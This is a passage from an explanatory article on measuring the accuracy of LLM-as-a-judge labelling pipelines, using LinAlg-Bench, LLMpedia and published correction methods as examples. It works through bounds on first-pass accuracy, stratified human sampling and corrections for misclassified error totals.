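The paper also reports that a "third pass" resolved disagreements, but doesn't specify whose. If two people labelled each response and a third settled their differences, that would be good practice. If the disagreements were between a person and the pipeline, the third pass may have moved some human labels towards the pipeline's. The paper doesn't report how often people agreed with each other, so it's hard to tell whether 89.7% is close to the best any labeller could do.

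The pipeline might do worse on new responses, because the 593 may include some that the researchers used to revise the prompts. The paper also doesn't report agreement with human labels separately for each label, so strong results on hallucinations could hide weak ones on "wrong method".

The biggest gap is that the paper doesn't report first-pass accuracy. The verifier may have corrected many mistakes to reach the final accuracy of 92.6%, or the first pass may already have been that accurate. Agarwal and colleagues could find out by comparing the first-pass labels with the same 593 human labels, which would require no new labelling.

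### What the published figures imply about the first pass

The agreement rate and the final error rate put bounds on first-pass accuracy, assuming that the verifier replaced every label it didn't confirm and that the hand-labelled responses are representative of their matrix size.

Let A be the agreement rate and e the share of final labels that are wrong. Each wrong final label is either a wrong label that the verifier confirmed or a wrong replacement.

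- First-pass accuracy is lowest if every final error is a wrong label that the verifier confirmed. All the replacements are then right, so every disputed first-pass label was wrong. The first pass was right only on the confirmed labels minus those errors, or A − e.
- It is highest if every final error is a right label that the verifier replaced. All the confirmed labels are then right, and so were the labels that the verifier spoiled, which gives A + e.

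First-pass accuracy (p) therefore lies between these limits:

A − e ≤ p ≤ A + e

| Matrix size | Agreement rate (A) | Final error rate (e) | First-pass accuracy (p) | Final accuracy | Change from the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 83.0% | 0% | 83.0% | 100% | +17.0 points |
| 4×4 | 83.2% | 3.3% | 79.9%–86.5% | 96.7% | +10.2 to +16.8 points |
| 5×5 | 82.0% | 10.3% | 71.7%–92.3% | 89.7% | −2.6 to +18.0 points |

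On these assumptions, the check clearly helped at 3×3 and 4×4. At 5×5 it could have helped a lot or done slight harm. It would have done harm only if more than 98% of the confirmed labels were right and the first judge was also right in at least 43% of the disputes, which would be an odd combination. The ranges don't include sampling error, which adds about three points either way to the final accuracy at 5×5.

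### Whether the disputed labels changed at all

The first assumption may be wrong, because LinAlg-Bench keeps some disputed labels, such as flagged ones. If it kept all of them, the check would have changed no labels, and first-pass accuracy would equal final accuracy.

At the two smaller sizes, the verifier replaced some labels. For example, one 3×3 failure has the final label "false verification", which the first pass apparently never used at 3×3, judging by the published agreement rates.

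The 5×5 figures look different, because nine of the eleven confirmation rates fit the final label counts exactly and the other two, for "hallucination" and "arithmetic error", are close. For example, the verifier confirmed 68.1% of the "misread input" labels, which is 32 out of 47, and 47 is also the final count for that label. The same is true of "wrong method" (28 out of 41), "truncated response" (7 out of 11) and "memory loss" (4 out of 7). If the verifier had replaced many of the roughly 119 disputed labels, the first-pass and final counts should differ for most labels.

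One explanation is that the pipeline kept nearly all the disputed labels at 5×5. The check would then have had almost no effect on accuracy there, because accuracy can't change by more than the share of labels replaced. Ten replacements among 662 labels could change it by at most 1.5 points. The researchers may instead have grouped the 5×5 rates by final label, in which case we can't infer anything about replacements from the match.

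The data released by Agarwal and colleagues may settle this. According to the dataset card, it has one row per failure and more than 20 columns. If these include both the first-pass label and the final one, counting the rows where they differ would take a few minutes.

### A sample that answers the question

A developer can avoid this detective work by saving both labels and the verdict for every response, and then having people label a sample. The sample should include many disputed cases. A confirmed label is the same before and after the check, so only the disputed ones can reveal whether the check improved accuracy:

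change in accuracy = share disputed × (share where the verifier is right − share where the first judge is right)

The confirmed cases are still necessary for estimating how accurate the labels are overall and how many mistakes the verifier missed. A procedure could go like this:

1. Finish revising the prompts, then run both calls on responses that nobody used for the revisions.
2. Sort the results into confirmed, replaced and flagged labels, and draw a random sample from each group.
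3. Shuffle the samples together and give people the problem, the response, the correct answer and the taxonomy, but neither label and no sign of which group a case came from. No model should help to make these reference labels.
4. Have two people label each response separately, report how often they agree, and let a third person settle the rest without seeing the pipeline's labels.
5. Compare the human labels with both the first-pass and the final labels, and weight each group by its share of all the labels.

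Suppose a pipeline labels 4,000 failures. The verifier confirms 3,300 of them (82.5%) and replaces the other 700, with no flags. People label 200 cases from each group, with these invented results:

| | All labels | Labels in the sample | Labels each case represents | First judge right | Final label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 3,300 | 200 | 16.5 | 188 (94%) | 188 (94%) |
| Disputed | 700 | 200 | 3.5 | 60 (30%) | 110 (55%) |

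In the other 30 disputed cases (15%), neither call was right. Multiplying by the weights gives the accuracy before and after the check:

before = (188 × 16.5 + 60 × 3.5) / 4,000 = 82.8%

after = (188 × 16.5 + 110 × 3.5) / 4,000 = 87.2%

The check therefore improved accuracy by 4.4 points. Without the weights, accuracy would seem to rise from 62.0% to 74.5%, because disputed cases make up half of the sample but only 17.5% of the labels.

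The same figures give the verifier's rates. The verifier confirmed 3,102 of the 3,312 labels that the first pass got right, so its confirmation rate on right labels (t) is 0.94. It rejected 490 of the 688 labels that the first pass got wrong, so its rejection rate on wrong labels (s) is 0.71. It gave the right replacement for 385 of those 490, so the repair rate (c) is 0.79.

The 4.4-point gain has a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points either way. A simple random sample of 400 would contain only about 70 disputed cases, and its margin would be 3.8 points. Matching the precision of the 400 would take about 1,200 randomly chosen cases. The estimate of s is rougher because it depends on only 12 confirmed labels that turned out to be wrong, and the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

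These results can also help a developer choose how to handle disputed labels. Keeping them all would have left accuracy at 82.8%, while having a person correctly label all 700 disputed responses would have raised it to 95.1%. The developer can decide whether the eight-point gain over automatic replacement is worth the time spent labelling.

### Correcting the reported totals

Human labels can also correct the published count of each type of error, even when nobody has time to fix individual labels. In the earlier example of 100 failures, the judge reported 30 sign errors and 45 arithmetic errors because it mislabelled ten sign errors.

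Suppose a judge labels 30 errors as sign errors and 45 as arithmetic errors. A human-labelled sample shows that it recognizes 75% of sign errors, calls the rest arithmetic errors and makes no other mistakes. The true number of sign errors is then 30 / 0.75 = 40. The judge mislabelled ten of these as arithmetic errors, so the true number of arithmetic errors is 45 − 10 = 35. This calculation corrects both totals without identifying which ten labels are wrong.

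Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general version. For each label, the reported share is a sum over all the true labels:

reported share of label X = sum over every true label Y of (how often a Y case gets label X) × (true share of Y)

The human-labelled sample provides estimates of how often the pipeline assigns each label to items with a given true label. Combining these rates with the shares the pipeline reports gives one equation per label. The unknowns are the true shares, also one per label, and software can solve for them. If the pipeline has a verifier, the error rates have to be measured on the final labels, because the first-pass labels contain different errors.

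The researchers tested this on 1,000 simulated paper reviews with six possible scores. The simulated judge avoided extreme scores, and the researchers measured its errors on 200 items with known scores. The first three columns of numbers are the paper's averages over ten runs. The last column is the standard deviation of the corrected count in a single run, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

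| Score | True count | Judge's count | Corrected count | Spread in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reject | 50 | 39.8 | 53.7 | 12 |
| Reject | 150 | 127.1 | 149.9 | 19 |
| Weak reject | 300 | 321.6 | 279.9 | 37 |
| Weak accept | 250 | 311.7 | 264.5 | 37 |
| Accept | 200 | 156.5 | 195.0 | 22 |
| Strong accept | 50 | 43.2 | 57.0 | 12 |

On average, the correction removed most of the error in the "reject", "weak accept" and "accept" counts. For the other three scores, the corrected counts vary between runs by more than the judge's average error. A researcher has only one run, so correcting those counts could easily make them worse.

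Error labels would make this harder, because a taxonomy with ten labels has 90 error rates to estimate, and labels as rare as "memory loss" have far too few cases to estimate theirs. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories before applying the correction.

Sometimes it is better to ignore the judge and estimate the totals from the human labels alone. When Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on the same number of human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough. Agarwal and colleagues have human labels for more than half of the failures in their study, so they could publish the human totals for each matrix size next to the pipeline's.

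### Error rates from a different set of responses

The correction assumes that the pipeline mislabels each kind of error as often in the full data as in the human-labelled sample, but the mix of errors can differ between the two. If sign errors are more common in the sample than in the full data, the estimate of how often the pipeline recognizes a sign error is still valid. The share of "sign error" labels that are correct would be different in the full data, because it depends on how common sign errors are.

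The assumption fails if the responses become harder to label. In LinAlg-Bench, for example, error rates measured on small matrices would be wrong for large ones. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group, and combining the results.

The tested model can matter as much as the length. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied judges that marked answers right or wrong, and scored each one by the equivalent of t + s − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it marked answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions, the scores were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40.

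The two-category correction divides by the score, so a low score magnifies any error in the reported share. A two-point error becomes a four-point error in the corrected share when the score is 0.5, and a 20-point error when it is 0.1.

Using one set of error rates for both models can then reverse a comparison. In Fiedler's biology test, one corrected estimate ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. In a simulation where the judge scored 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's score for each model, with a confidence interval, before trusting a corrected comparison.

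A benchmark that compares how ten models fail needs human labels for failures from all ten. This is especially important for LinAlg-Bench, because Gemini is both the judge and one of the tested models. In the final data, none of the 270 errors labeled as sign errors came from Gemini. That may well be accurate, since Gemini was one of the strongest models, but the labels a judge gives its own failures should be checked separately.

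### When the mistakes cancel out

When a pipeline confuses two labels equally often in each direction, both totals stay right even though individual labels are wrong. Whether the mistakes cancel depends on how common each error is. Suppose a pipeline mislabels 10% of sign errors as arithmetic errors and 10% of arithmetic errors as sign errors. With 100 of each, the mistakes cancel. With 300 sign errors and 100 arithmetic errors, the pipeline mislabels 30 sign errors but only 10 arithmetic errors, so it reports 280 and 120. Mistakes that cancel on one dataset may therefore not cancel on another.

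*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) gives a real example of this problem. GPT-5 mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and GPT-4.1 nano compared claims from a sample of the articles with Wikipedia. GPT-4.1 nano labelled 68.4% of the claims "supported", 1.2% "refuted" and 30.5% "insufficient", meaning the evidence didn't settle the matter.

A person then reviewed 99 of these labels, 33 of each kind:

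| Judge's label | Labels reviewed | Person agreed | Person's published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 33 | 29 | 37 |
| Refuted | 33 | 27 | 24 |
| Insufficient | 33 | 31 | 38 |

The person disagreed with 12 labels, but the number of supported claims rose only from 33 to 37. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the disagreements largely cancel each other out and that the 68.4% figure is robust.

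But the sample contained equal numbers of each label, while the real data contained 57 times as many "supported" labels as "refuted" ones. In the sample, the supported claims that the judge had wrongly labeled refuted outnumbered the four claims it had wrongly labeled supported. In the real data, too few claims are labeled refuted to offset the wrong "supported" labels. If 29 out of 33 "supported" labels are right, the correctly labeled ones make up 60.1% of all claims. Adding every supported claim that the judge might have put in the other two groups raises this to about 62%. Weighting the labels by their frequency in the real data therefore lowers the share of supported claims by six to eight points instead of raising it.

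That estimate is rough, because it depends on four disagreements among 33 labels. The person also saw the judge's label before deciding, which may have raised agreement. And the published totals contain a mistake, since someone who agreed with 27 "refuted" labels can't have counted only 24 refuted claims.
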